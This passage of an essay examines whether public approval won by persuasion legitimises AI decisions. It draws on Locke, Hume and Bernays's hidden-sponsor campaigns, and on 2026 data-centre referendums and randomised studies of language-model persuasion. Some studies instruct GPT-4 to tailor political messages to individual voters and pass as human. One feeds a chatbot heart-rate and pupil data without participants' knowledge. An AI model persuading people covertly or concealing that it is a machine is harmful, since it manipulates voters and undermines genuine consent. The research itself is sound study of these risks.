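# Engineered consent and AI persuasion: when public approval can make decisions about AI legitimate

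## What the consent of the governed means, and which AI decisions depend on it

The consent of the governed is the idea that rule is rightful only if the people subject to it have agreed to it, either directly or through fair procedures. Governments and companies increasingly need such agreement for decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), most visibly when they want to build the data centres that run it. In 1947 Edward Bernays, an American public-relations adviser, wrote of "engineering" consent, meaning the use of planned research and persuasion to produce public support on a sponsor's behalf. AI systems that write and converse can now do much of the persuading. This gives a new form to the old question in political philosophy of whether support won by such means gives anyone the right to act on it.

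On 3 November 2026, voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a ballot measure that requires the city to win a referendum before it approves any plan worth more than $450 million for a former General Motors plant it owns. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) reports that the measure received 62.82% of the vote in unofficial results. A proposal to build an 11-building data centre campus on the site had prompted the measure. The city council was considering that proposal in February, at an estimated cost of $8 billion (Ballotpedia, 2026), but it later collapsed.

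Suppose a developer comes back with a new plan and wins that referendum. The developer already had the money to build, and the police could already have kept protesters off the land. But if it had built without the vote, the residents would still have the complaint that a decision about their town had gone ahead without them. A yes vote should remove that complaint, or at least most of its force.

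Almost all philosophers share the view, set out in *Consent and Normativity*, that valid consent turns an impermissible act into a permissible one. Cutting a patient open is a serious wrong if the surgeon does it without asking, but it is treatment if the patient has validly consented. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, explains this change in terms of a duty that one person owes to another. The surgeon owes the patient a duty not to cut, and the patient's consent cancels it, so the surgeon no longer wrongs the patient by cutting, other things being equal. The permission holds only between those two people. By the same reasoning, Janesville's voters could release a developer from duties owed to them, but hardly from duties owed to a neighbouring town that draws on the same water or power.

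Saying yes does not always have this effect. Dougherty (2021) asks in *Consent*, among other things, how informed, free and competent the person must be, whether consent requires an outward act or only an inner attitude, and which actions it covers. Consent is valid when no deception, pressure or other defect cancels it. Which defects cancel consent is a large subject, but the questions about outward acts and coverage already matter for a town vote.

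### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

A patient's consent binds only the patient, but a vote also binds the people who opposed the measure. In Janesville, about 37% of voters said no and still live under the new rule. The classic attempt to explain why is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke starts from the premise that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. He argues that people who agree to form a community thereby agree to let the majority decide for everyone. His reasons are practical. A single body has to move one way, and it moves where the greater force carries it. Unanimity is "next to impossible" because illness and business keep people away from the assembly and because their interests conflict. On this account, the losing voters in Janesville consented to membership in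 the community and its rules, though not to the measure itself.

Locke distinguishes two ways of consenting to a government. Express consent is an open declaration or promise, and it makes a person a full and permanent member of the society. Anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory gives tacit consent, whether by owning land, taking a lodging for a week or merely travelling on the highway. Tacit consent obliges the person to obey the laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts, but Locke holds that living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member of it. This is a problem for his theory because few native-born citizens of any country have ever made the express promise, so on a strict reading most of them are not members of their own society.

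In *Of the Original Contract*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued against tacit consent. He said a person can consent by implication only if he "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice", and people born under a government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth. Most of them also can't leave. Hume's examples are a peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages, and a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

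Hume also rejected the historical claim that governments began in consent. He thought almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, often when a bold leader used violence or "false pretences" and kept his opponents from learning how many they were. In the few cases where people seemed to consent, so much fraud or violence was involved that their consent carried little authority. Hume still considered consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but he thought it was very rare. In his view, the ordinary duty to obey exists because society could not survive without obedience. The duty to keep promises has the same basis, so he saw nothing to gain by deriving the duty to obey from a promise.

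His objection is weaker against a vote, because the people who voted in Janesville knew that the matter depended on their choice. It is much stronger against the claim that residents have accepted a data centre because they stayed in town while it was built. In Port Washington, another Wisconsin city, about two-thirds of voters backed a measure in April 2026 that gave them more power over development incentives, but a $15 billion Oracle campus is already under construction there, Schulz notes.

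A third version, hypothetical consent, does not require actual agreement. Immanuel Kant accepted Hume's point about violent origins and turned the social contract into a test, by which a law is right only if everyone subject to it could have consented to it. The American philosopher John Rawls later held that political power is legitimate when its use accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also gives the main objection, from the philosopher A. John Simmons. He argues that such tests show at most that an arrangement is morally defensible. In his view, a particular state gains the right to bind particular people only if they actually agree.

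If hypothetical consent were enough to make a project legitimate, a sponsor with a good project would not need to campaign for it, because it would be legitimate whatever people thought of it. A sponsor who campaigns for public approval is seeking actual consent, and so has to answer questions about how people came to give it.

### Legitimacy as a belief and as a right

"Legitimacy" has two senses, and arguments about public approval often slide from one to the other. For the German sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe in its authority, because of tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in legal rules. Surveys can measure this belief. In the normative sense, legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, whether or not anyone believes that the right exists. A government that people obey has effective authority, but it is legitimate in this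 second sense only if it has the right it claims.

An authority can have the right to make a decision without people believing that it does, and the reverse can also happen. A council may follow every rule while the town remains convinced that somebody has bought it, or a town may fully believe in a decision it made on the basis of invented figures. Because persuasion works on beliefs, a successful campaign can raise legitimacy in Weber's sense almost by definition. It is harder to say whether persuasion can also create the right to decide.

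According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign whom people promise to obey under threat is as legitimate as one they set up by agreement, so long as the sovereign protects them. By that standard, approval won through clever advertising would also confer legitimacy, though few people would accept that standard for their own town council. David Beetham, a British political theorist, takes a middle position: power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing it is legitimate. On that view, a campaign that changes people's opinion of a project does not by itself show that the project meets their standards.

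### Three kinds of approval

The strongest form of public approval is a binding vote on the measure itself. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, distinguishes two main versions in American local law. An initiative proposes a new policy, as in Janesville. A referendum in the narrow sense is a popular veto over a law that legislators have passed. In Frederick County, Maryland, organisers gathered enough signatures to seek one against an ordinance that had approved 2,600 acres for data centres. In both versions, the people affected answer a specific question and their answer has legal effect, so these votes are the best candidates for something like consent to a particular project.

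Even so, it covers only what the ballot asked. Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 in November 2026 against a tighter review process for large developments, and Greenwood (2026) covered the result under the headline *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The mayor, who had opposed the tighter process, rejected that reading, saying that the proposal also applied to other businesses and would have been a financial burden on a city of Harwood's size. Voting against a tighter review process does not approve any particular data centre, so a developer who cited the 325 votes as permission would be claiming more than the voters gave.

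In elections, by contrast, voters choose representatives, who then decide many things that nobody mentioned during the campaign. Harwood's existing data centre project came about this way. The city council rezoned 320 acres for it in September 2025, and an advocate of the later ballot measure said that the speed of the project had "blindsided" residents. The council had authority to rezone, which on Locke's theory comes from the residents' own agreement. But that authority covers town business in general, so it is weak evidence that residents wanted this project. Campaigns sometimes tie a vote more closely to a particular issue. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes how Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres a central theme, though a vote count can't show how many people voted for him because of it.

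Some laws formally require the approval of representatives. Pennsylvania now requires local government to consent before the state issues permits for a data centre, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods. Residents consent only indirectly, through the officials they elect.

Informal support includes polls, petitions, letters to a council and advisory votes. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters in an advisory referendum opposed data centres for AI (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*), but the council can still legally approve them. An Ohio poll that Trapnell cites found 71% support for a temporary ban on new construction. How much authority such figures carry depends partly on Dougherty's question of whether consent requires an outward act. If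 consent is an attitude, a good poll is direct evidence of it. But if consent is an act of permitting something, a poll cannot supply it, because respondents are reporting opinions, not authorising anything. The second view seems closer to how people treat polls, since nobody thinks the Ohio result imposed a ban.

Letters and petitions are even weaker evidence, because the people who send them select themselves and a council may struggle to confirm who they are. They still matter, because officials read and act on them, and few of the safeguards around a ballot, such as a voter register and a limit of one vote per person, apply to them.

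### Decisions that go to no vote

An AI deployment decision is a choice to build, install, release or permit an AI system or the facilities that run it. Data centres need land, power and permits, so companies that build them have to deal with councils and voters. Companies usually don't have to do this to release a new AI model. Their managers decide to train and sell it within the limits the law sets, and the public has a say only through the legislators who write those limits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, complains that companies are pursuing potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

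Hume's reply to Locke's example of the traveller on the highway also applies if a company argues that people consent to its product by using it. Use shows consent only where refusal is a real option, which is doubtful for a worker whose employer has adopted the system. On Healey's account, a user can waive duties that the company owes to that user, but this does not waive its duties to people who never use the product and may lose work or safety because of it.

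In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". In a newsletter soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

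The statement includes no test for its second condition, public buy-in, but polling could provide one. A commenter on the copy of the text that plex (2025) posted on a forum as *Statement on Superintelligence* quoted survey results in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. It is fairly clear from these results that buy-in was missing in 2025. It is less clear whether buy-in would require 51% support or 75%, in one country or in every country the technology would affect, and in a single survey or over several years. A vote in a national legislature would have clearer authority, and if the ban were a law, lifting it would presumably require such a vote. A referendum would have clearer authority still, but no electorate covers the whole world.

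"Buy-in" also describes an attitude, closer to Weber's belief than to an act of permission, and the condition as written includes nothing about how people come to hold that attitude. A company that wanted the ban lifted would therefore have a strong reason to produce it, perhaps with the AI systems it already had. The requirement of scientific consensus offers some protection, because winning over the public does not satisfy it. But on a literal reading, the company could meet the buy-in condition with engineered consent.

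### How researchers measure persuasion

How serious that possibility is depends on how well AI systems persuade, and following the evidence requires a few technical terms. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT and similar products run on such models. Unlike a leaflet, a model writes each reply afresh, so it can answer an individual voter's objection.

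To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers run a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people to a treatment group, which receives the message, or a control group, which receives nothing or something irrelevant, and then ask both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because two large groups formed this way will be alike on average in everything except the message. If people chose for themselves whether to discuss politics with a chatbot, those who did might differ in other ways from those who did not.

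The effect size is the difference between the groups afterwards. If 48% of the treatment group supports a data centre and 45% of the control group does, the effect is 3 percentage points. When people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

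Whether an effect is large enough to change the result of a vote depends on the margin. Port Washington's measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). A campaign that reached every voter and moved 3 in every 100 from yes to no would have shifted about 122 votes, but defeating the measure required shifting 670. The same campaign would reverse a result of 52 to 48. Real campaigns reach only some voters, and opinions that shift during an experiment may shift back before election day. Effect size also doesn't distinguish accurate arguments from lies, since either can move the same number of voters.

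## How Edward Bernays set out to engineer consent

Edward Bernays sold persuasion for most of the twentieth century without experiments of this kind. In *Manipulating Public Opinion*, Bernays (1928) conceded that nobody could measure human relations as precisely as physical ones, and that some results of his own work were "hard to measure with a slide rule". He came to the United States from Vienna as a baby and later took a degree in agriculture. During the First World War he held a junior post at the Committee on Public Information, the US government's propaganda agency, and left convinced that the methods used to build support for the war would also work in peacetime. From the 1920s he ran a New York firm with his wife, Doris Fleischman, and called himself a "counsel on public relations".

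Bernays gave the work its best-known name in his 1947 essay *The Engineering of Consent*. He compared the campaigner to a civil engineer, who analyses every element of a site before building a bridge. He thought planning distinguished his profession from that of the old press agent, who simply tried to get a client into the newspapers.

### The procedure

Bernays later edited a book with the same title as the essay, *The Engineering of Consent* (Bernays, Cutler and colleagues, 1955). It sets out a sequence of steps that starts with the goal and reaches the public only near the end.

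The sponsor first states exactly what people should do. A Red Cross drive, for example, sets a sum of money and a deadline. According to the 1947 essay, a campaign can strengthen existing support, get supporters to act, convert opponents or disrupt hostile opinions. A sponsor can therefore win a vote without converting many people if enough existing supporters turn out.

Bernays's next step was to research the public. He wanted to know what people believed, why, and whether they got their ideas from bartenders, a comic strip or the editorial page of the *New York Times*. He recommended polls and also long rounds of interviews with union officials, ministers, editors and the heads of women's clubs. Through the interviews, he learned what these leaders thought and could find out which of them would campaign for his client.

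If the research shows that the public will not accept the goal, the sponsor has to revise it, and sometimes the product as well. One manufacturer discovered that Orthodox Jews would not buy its vegetable shortening because it broke their dietary laws. The company changed the shortening, then sought the approval of religious leaders and of hospitals that kept those laws strictly. This is the most attractive part of the method, because the company met a real objection and the customers then approved of a product that suited them better.

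The campaigner then picks themes, which connect the goal to desires people already have, and symbols, which convey the themes quickly. For example, a campaign can sell milk to Americans as healthy but hardly as exotic. A change of wording may be enough to shift opinion. Bernays had heard that the British public criticised wartime "evacuation hospitals" for giving the wounded cursory treatment, and that the criticism vanished once the authorities renamed them "evacuation posts". In his account, the care stayed the same but people stopped expecting more.

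To spread his themes, Bernays recruited people whom others already followed. In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) gives the example of a meat packer that wants to sell more bacon. An old-fashioned advertiser would tell people to eat bacon, while Bernays would ask who influences what people eat, conclude that doctors do, and get them to say publicly that bacon is wholesome.

Bernays also had to give newspapers something to report. He thought news consisted of acts that break with routine, so a campaigner should arrange such acts. When small felt hats were ruining the makers of larger trimmed ones, a committee of artists chose six beautiful women to model the trimmed hats at the Hotel Astor in New York, and photographs of the event went to newspapers across the country. Bernays reported that within ten days the industry was "humming". The only sales evidence he gave came from one manufacturer, who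 said he had sold no large trimmed hats before the show and thousands after it.

How fast a campaign moves depends on its deadline and budget. Bernays and colleagues say a well-funded candidate three months from an election should reach every possible group at once and accept some waste. A poor school with no deadline should approach a few influential people slowly. Bernays thought politicians were bad at such calculations. He cited an estimate by the political campaigner Emily Newell Blair that a five-day speaking tour with a senator had reached 1,105 people whose votes might conceivably have changed, at a cost of $15.27 each.

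### Hidden desires and trusted leaders

Sigmund Freud was Bernays's uncle both by blood, as his mother's brother, and by marriage, as the husband of his father's sister. Bernays made sure his clients knew about the connection. He took from Freud's school the idea that people hide their motives from themselves. A man might think he is buying a car for transport, when he would rather walk and really wants a sign of his success. A campaigner who believed the man's explanation would advertise the car as transport and miss his real motive.

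Bernays took at least as much from crowd psychology, especially from the French writer Gustave Le Bon and the British surgeon Wilfred Trotter, who wrote about herd instinct. He concluded from their work that a group has impulses, habits and emotions in place of thoughts. He thought a group's first impulse is to follow a leader it trusts, and that it relies on clichés when it has no leader. He also thought people kept these loyalties even when alone in a room with the curtains drawn.

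If hidden desires decide what people do, a campaigner has to identify those desires, but if leaders decide, he has to win over the leaders. Bernays mostly did the latter. *Manipulating Public Opinion* describes about a dozen campaigns, and none of them depends on a repressed desire. Velvet came back into fashion, by his account, because an agent persuaded Paris dressmakers to use it. American silk gained prestige from an exhibition at the Louvre. For a conference in Atlanta against lynching and racial discrimination, the organisers put white southerners on the platform with Black speakers, because southerners would carry more weight on a southern question. Freud's work supplied some of Bernays's vocabulary and probably helped him sell his services, but the campaigns relied on respected people and newspaper coverage.

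Following a trusted authority is often sensible, since nobody can test every food. A doctor's advice about bacon is good evidence so long as the doctor formed the opinion independently. The Atlanta ministers seem to have formed theirs independently, as they had publicly supported better relations between the races before anyone approached them. A doctor's advice is more doubtful evidence when the doctor gives it because a meat packer's adviser suggested it. Bernays said that leaders would lend their names only where a campaign also served their own interests. That gives some protection against outright falsehood, but the patient still has no way to know whether anyone prompted the doctor, or who did.

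Sometimes he aimed to hide the sponsor's role entirely. To sell pianos, he proposed getting decorators and architects to make music rooms fashionable, so that a family with an empty corner would think of buying a piano. The thought would come to the buyer "as his own idea". He accepted limits to this power. He wrote that no campaign could bring back the old-style corset, and that the public was not a mass that anyone could mould at will.

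### The cigarette march of 1929

The American Tobacco Company, which made Lucky Strike cigarettes, paid for his most famous campaign. Its president, George W. Hill, complained that women smoked indoors but not on the street, and thought that getting them to smoke outdoors would nearly double his female market. Bernays consulted A. A. Brill, a psychiatrist who had studied under Freud. Brill told him that some women saw cigarettes as symbols of freedom, and that cigarettes became "torches of freedom" because people associated them with men. This time a theory of hidden desire did shape the plan, which was for young women to smoke during New York's Easter parade.

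*Edward Bernays* (Mostegel, 2019) describes how Bernays hid American Tobacco's sponsorship of a women's smoking protest. His secretary, Bertha Hunt, posed as a women's rights campaigner and signed telegrams inviting debutantes to smoke on Fifth Avenue "in the interests of equality of the sexes". She told the *New York World* that the idea had come to her when a man asked her to put out her cigarette in the street. On 31 March 1929, about ten women smoked as they walked. Newspapers reported a protest against a taboo, but no press report named Bernays or American Tobacco.

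A careful reader could have guessed that the event was a publicity stunt. The *New York Times* report, quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*, mentioned that two of the women named their cigarette brand when asked, and some papers did suspect a stunt. Still, only the year before, Bernays had promised in *Propaganda* that a public relations counsel clearly labels the source of his material for editors. Even as written, that promise protected editors and not their readers, and in 1929 the editors had no label either.

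The evidence for the march's effect is much weaker. Bernays said in his 1965 memoir that the march had caused a national stir, and historians tended to believe him. In *Recruiting Women Smokers*, Brandt (1996), a historian of medicine, credits it with "touching off a national debate" but relies heavily on Bernays's recollections. Brandt also shows that observers had already noticed a significant rise in women's smoking by 1916, and that a New York theatre had opened a smoking lounge for women in 1922. He warns against treating Hill and Bernays as conspirators who made women smoke.

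In *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, Murphree (2015) found that newspapers gave the march considerable coverage, but that it was far less admiring than Bernays had claimed. She judged that the march probably never had the influence attributed to it. The *New York World* headlined its story "Paraders Ignore 10 Girl Smokers". In *Teaching the Article*, Murphree explains that she examined more than 250 articles, many of them copies of the same wire stories, and that earlier historians had generally used Bernays as their only source. American Heritage's *Public Relations Campaign* (2025) calls the march the most overrated campaign in the history of American public relations.

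None of these accounts gives a figure for how many women started smoking outdoors because of the march. Even a jump in sales after Easter would not provide one, because women's smoking was already increasing and there was no control group that had not heard about the march. But the deception is well documented. Whether or not they bought cigarettes, people were misled into thinking that an advertisement they read about was a protest.

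### United Fruit and Guatemala

Bernays's work for the United Fruit Company had far higher stakes. The company grew bananas in Guatemala and owned a great deal of land there. In 1952 the elected government of Jacobo Árbenz passed a land reform and used it to take over much of the land that the company was not farming. In June 1954 a coup organised by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) overthrew Árbenz. United Fruit was paying Bernays during these years, and he worked to persuade Americans that communism was taking hold in Guatemala.

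Mostegel lists the Middle America Information Bureau among the innocuous-sounding associations that Bernays set up purely for publicity. Its name suggests a research office and gives no hint of the banana company behind it. It is unclear how many editors knew of the connection. Bernays also arranged for American journalists to tour Guatemala at the company's expense. Readers saw the resulting articles in newspapers they trusted, and would not usually have known that he had planned the trip.

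There is little serious doubt that Bernays ran such a campaign, but the popular claim that his publicity brought about the coup is less certain. President Eisenhower's administration had its own Cold War reasons to fear a left-wing government in Central America. The CIA also acted in secret, so nobody asked the American public to approve the operation. Hostile coverage may have made the coup easier to carry out and to defend afterwards. We would need to know what Eisenhower would have done without that coverage to measure its effect, and Bernays is not a reliable source on this because he benefited professionally from seeming influential.

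Even if the campaign had persuaded every American reader, the coup would not have been legitimate. The overthrown government belonged to the Guatemalans, who were not the campaign's audience, and on Healey's account American readers could not waive the Guatemalans' rights.

### The democratic defence

Bernays considered his work compatible with democracy. In his 1947 essay, he argued that freedom of speech and of the press include a right to persuade, and called the engineering of consent "the very essence of the democratic process". A government that may not command people's opinions has to win them over, and so does everyone who opposes it. In *Manipulating Public Opinion*, he wrote that kings and priests had once controlled public opinion, whereas now anybody could try to change it. He preferred open competition to the alternative he imagined, a committee of wise men who would choose everyone's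 rulers, clothes and food.

Bernays also wrote in 1947 that the average American adult had only six years of schooling, and that in a crisis a leader often could not wait for the public to reach even a general understanding. He argued that such a leader had to use persuasion but also had a duty to bring about "as complete an understanding as possible", and that persuasion should never displace education. His techniques had changed very little since *Propaganda*, but his tone was gentler. The earlier book opens by praising the "conscious and intelligent manipulation" of the masses and later compares the process to an army regimenting its soldiers.

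The right to persuade people doesn't by itself establish that their support is valid consent. Free speech gives a developer in Janesville every right to campaign for a yes vote, but the listeners are the ones who consent, and a speaker can leave them badly misled without breaking the law. Bernays and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that laws on libel, slander and advertising restrain abuses of persuasion.

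Bernays made a bolder claim in *Propaganda*, that society had "voluntarily agreed" to let an "invisible government" of persuaders sift the facts and narrow its choices. Hume objected that people can consent tacitly only if they think they have a choice. His objection is especially strong here, because Bernays says on the book's first page that men we have never heard of do most of the governing.

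The argument from competition is better, since a rival can expose a false claim or offer a stronger reason. But it works only when the rival can afford to reply and knows there is something to answer. Bernays himself observed that the power to shape opinion tends to collect in a few hands because it is expensive. American Heritage recounts that in 1949 the American Medical Association fought national health insurance with the largest public-relations fund assembled up to that time. Concealment can also prevent a reply. Confectioners knew whom to blame and protested when Lucky Strike advertisements told women to reach for a cigarette instead of a sweet, but they could hardly have answered an advertisement that looked like ten women demanding equality.

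A leader facing a flood or an invasion may have to act before people understand why. The emergency or the powers of the leader's office then justify the action, not an agreement from people who did not know what they were agreeing to. The argument also depends on the leader being right about what is good for the public. Bernays admitted that demagogues could use the same techniques "with as much success" as anyone else. His safeguard was that an honourable counsel would refuse clients he considered antisocial, which leaves the decision to someone the client is paying. Bernays worked for American Tobacco under that rule. Brandt reports that near the end of his life, when he had joined the campaign against smoking, Bernays said the risks had been poorly understood at the time. That may well be true, but it also shows that the rule gives little protection when the counsel is mistaken.

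### Lippmann's "manufacture of consent"

Bernays's phrase echoes "the manufacture of consent", which Walter Lippmann, a journalist and a founding editor of *The New Republic*, used as a criticism in *Public Opinion* (1922). Lippmann argued that modern citizens have too little time to form sound judgements on every public question, especially about distant events they cannot see. He thought they depend on stereotypes, meaning simplified pictures in their heads that determine what they notice.

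Bernays accepted most of that diagnosis. In *Propaganda* he says that nobody could study all the economic, political and ethical evidence behind every question. But Lippmann wanted research bodies without a stake in the outcome to collect reliable information for government, business and the press. Bernays thought a client's adviser could make up for what people were unable to study themselves, and regarded stereotypes as a useful tool for doing so.

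In *Semantic Tyranny*, the media scholar Jansen (2013) accuses Bernays of hiding this disagreement to borrow Lippmann's prestige. She checked every use of Lippmann in Bernays's first book, *Crystallizing Public Opinion* (1923), against the original. Her best evidence concerns press agents. Lippmann had explained that organised groups hire them because they do not want to leave reporters to decide which facts to publish. Bernays twice quotes this explanation as if it were a recommendation, and both times he leaves out what follows, where Lippmann calls the publicity man "censor and propagandist, responsible only to his employers". Jansen also found that Bernays had made up a quotation about a revolution in the art of creating consent, though she considers this more careless than malicious.

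Jansen's case about the press agents is very hard to answer. Bernays did admit one difference with Lippmann elsewhere in the book. Lippmann held that propaganda depends on censorship. Bernays replied that people's own prejudices keep the facts from them, and that propaganda overcomes this censorship. Jansen takes this as proof that Bernays understood the criticism and chose to omit it. It also means that an attentive reader in 1923 could have seen that the two men disagreed, though not how deeply. Bernays went on saying into old age that Lippmann had supplied the theory and he the practice, and some later critics of public relations believed him.

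Lippmann's complaint applies even to a press agent who gives reporters only accurate statements. The agent still chooses which statements they receive, and does so for an employer whose interests readers may know nothing about.

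## How language models persuade: tailoring, argument and accuracy

A language model can choose different facts for each voter, whereas Lippmann's press agent sent the same set to every newspaper. Much of the worry about this is that a model given private data, such as someone's age, job and politics, could select the argument that will work on them. Since 2023 researchers have tested this in randomised experiments with more than 100,000 people. The models changed opinions, in some tests by more than campaign advertisements did, but the personal data contributed surprisingly little.

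### How a tailored message is made

Tailoring means changing a message to fit what the sender knows or infers about one recipient. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a working system for tailoring and published the instructions. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion and party. The researchers chose facts that a campaign could find in a real voter database. Software then put one to nine of these facts into a prompt, the text that tells a model what to write, along with the political position the message had to support.

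The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a standing instruction to act as an expert in microtargeting, which means using data about a person or small group to choose the message they receive. It had to use the facts about the reader to choose its arguments, tone and style without mentioning those facts, and it had to pass as human. It then wrote about 200 words for that one reader.

A developer in Janesville could do the same with a voter file. A retired car worker might read about construction jobs on the old General Motors site, and a parent of young children might read about tax revenue for schools. Neither would see the other's message or know that a program had written theirs to fit them.

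When a voter replies to a chatbot, the software adds the reply to the text the model works from, and the model's next message responds to it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the software gave ChatGPT a question about a common economic misconception and the participant's answer. ChatGPT then had three replies in which to change the person's mind. It was not told the person's age, income or party, but after the first exchange it could use what the person had written. Researchers who compare a tailored chatbot with a generic one usually remove only the profile that the model receives beforehand, so the generic chatbot still adapts to what people tell it.

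The data used for tailoring can also include information that people did not choose to reveal. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets and had a chatbot argue against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the headset passed measurements of their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, at first without their knowledge. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the sensor data and in 12 of 46 without it. Twenty-four people are far too few to establish whether sensor data makes a chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot with sensor data had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, so the data alone may not explain the difference.

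### What personal data adds

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, an opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

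When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, the odds that they agreed more with their opponent's side afterwards were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 81.2% is not the share of people who changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time when it and the human opponent were not equally persuasive.

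That comparison both replaces a human with a machine and adds the data. GPT-4 without the data had odds 21.9% higher than the human opponents, but this difference was not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the odds were roughly 49% higher with the data than without it.

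The original article reported that this gap was significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error and found that the gap was not significant (*Author Correction*, 2026). Their corrected estimate is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%, so the data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. The finding that GPT-4 with a profile beat the human opponents still stands, but those opponents were paid volunteers with a few minutes to write. They did no better when they had the same data, and the people who debated them became, on average, more attached to their own side of the debate.

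Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored with generic messages in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Some read a tailored message, some read a generic message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, the generic message raised support for the position by 6.20 percentage points and the tailored one by 4.83, a difference that chance could explain. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages raised support by 7.29 points, clearly less than the 11.94 points for the generic ones. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a reader instead of one made no measurable difference.

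Another group read messages that GPT-4 had tailored to false facts about them. These moved opinion by 3.12 points, half as much as the generic message, so a campaign with an out-of-date voter file might do better to send the generic message. As one explanation, Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 works from an oversimplified picture of each group, so a message for young Democrats could put off many actual young Democrats.

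Some researchers expected that tailoring might add more in conversation than in a single text. The largest test of that idea, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most participants talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with statements on it from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The more elaborate versions also used nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. Across all versions, personal data added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect that models had without it, or about a twentieth of the total. No method of tailoring added more than one point.

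Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict between these results. In Salvi and colleagues' study, 150 people faced each version of GPT-4, too few to detect a gain as small as 0.43 points on a 100-point scale and few enough for chance to produce a large estimate. The headline figures also measure different things, since 81.2% compares a model with a human and 0.43 compares the same model with and without tailoring. The format may matter too. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so picking the right argument may have counted for more than it does in a long conversation, where a model has room for several. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that personal data changed which points GPT-4 raised, since its style was much the same without the data.

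These experiments relied mainly on demographic facts and political views. A better case for tailoring comes from work on personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in all, the matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political advertisements that fit the viewer's personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned viewers about the targeting. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their own result does not rule out that AI tailoring can work.

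Other results give less support for tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), texts that GPT-4 had tailored to participants' individual profiles changed opinions no more than a neutral text did.

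Evidence about people's actions, rather than their opinions, is also mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) let people divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and charities after reading appeals for donations. Correct tailoring raised donations in one of their two experiments, and tailoring to the wrong person lowered them in the other. Ten cents is a very small sum, but giving it away costs the participant money, unlike moving a slider on a survey.

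The average benefit of tailoring messages with personal data looks small, so most of a chatbot's influence must come from something else. A campaign that already holds such data will probably still use it, because adding a few facts to a prompt takes almost no effort.

### Model size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiments to find out what makes language models persuasive. They report effects as average shifts in opinion on a 100-point scale, so an effect of 10 points does not mean that 10 more people in every 100 would vote yes.

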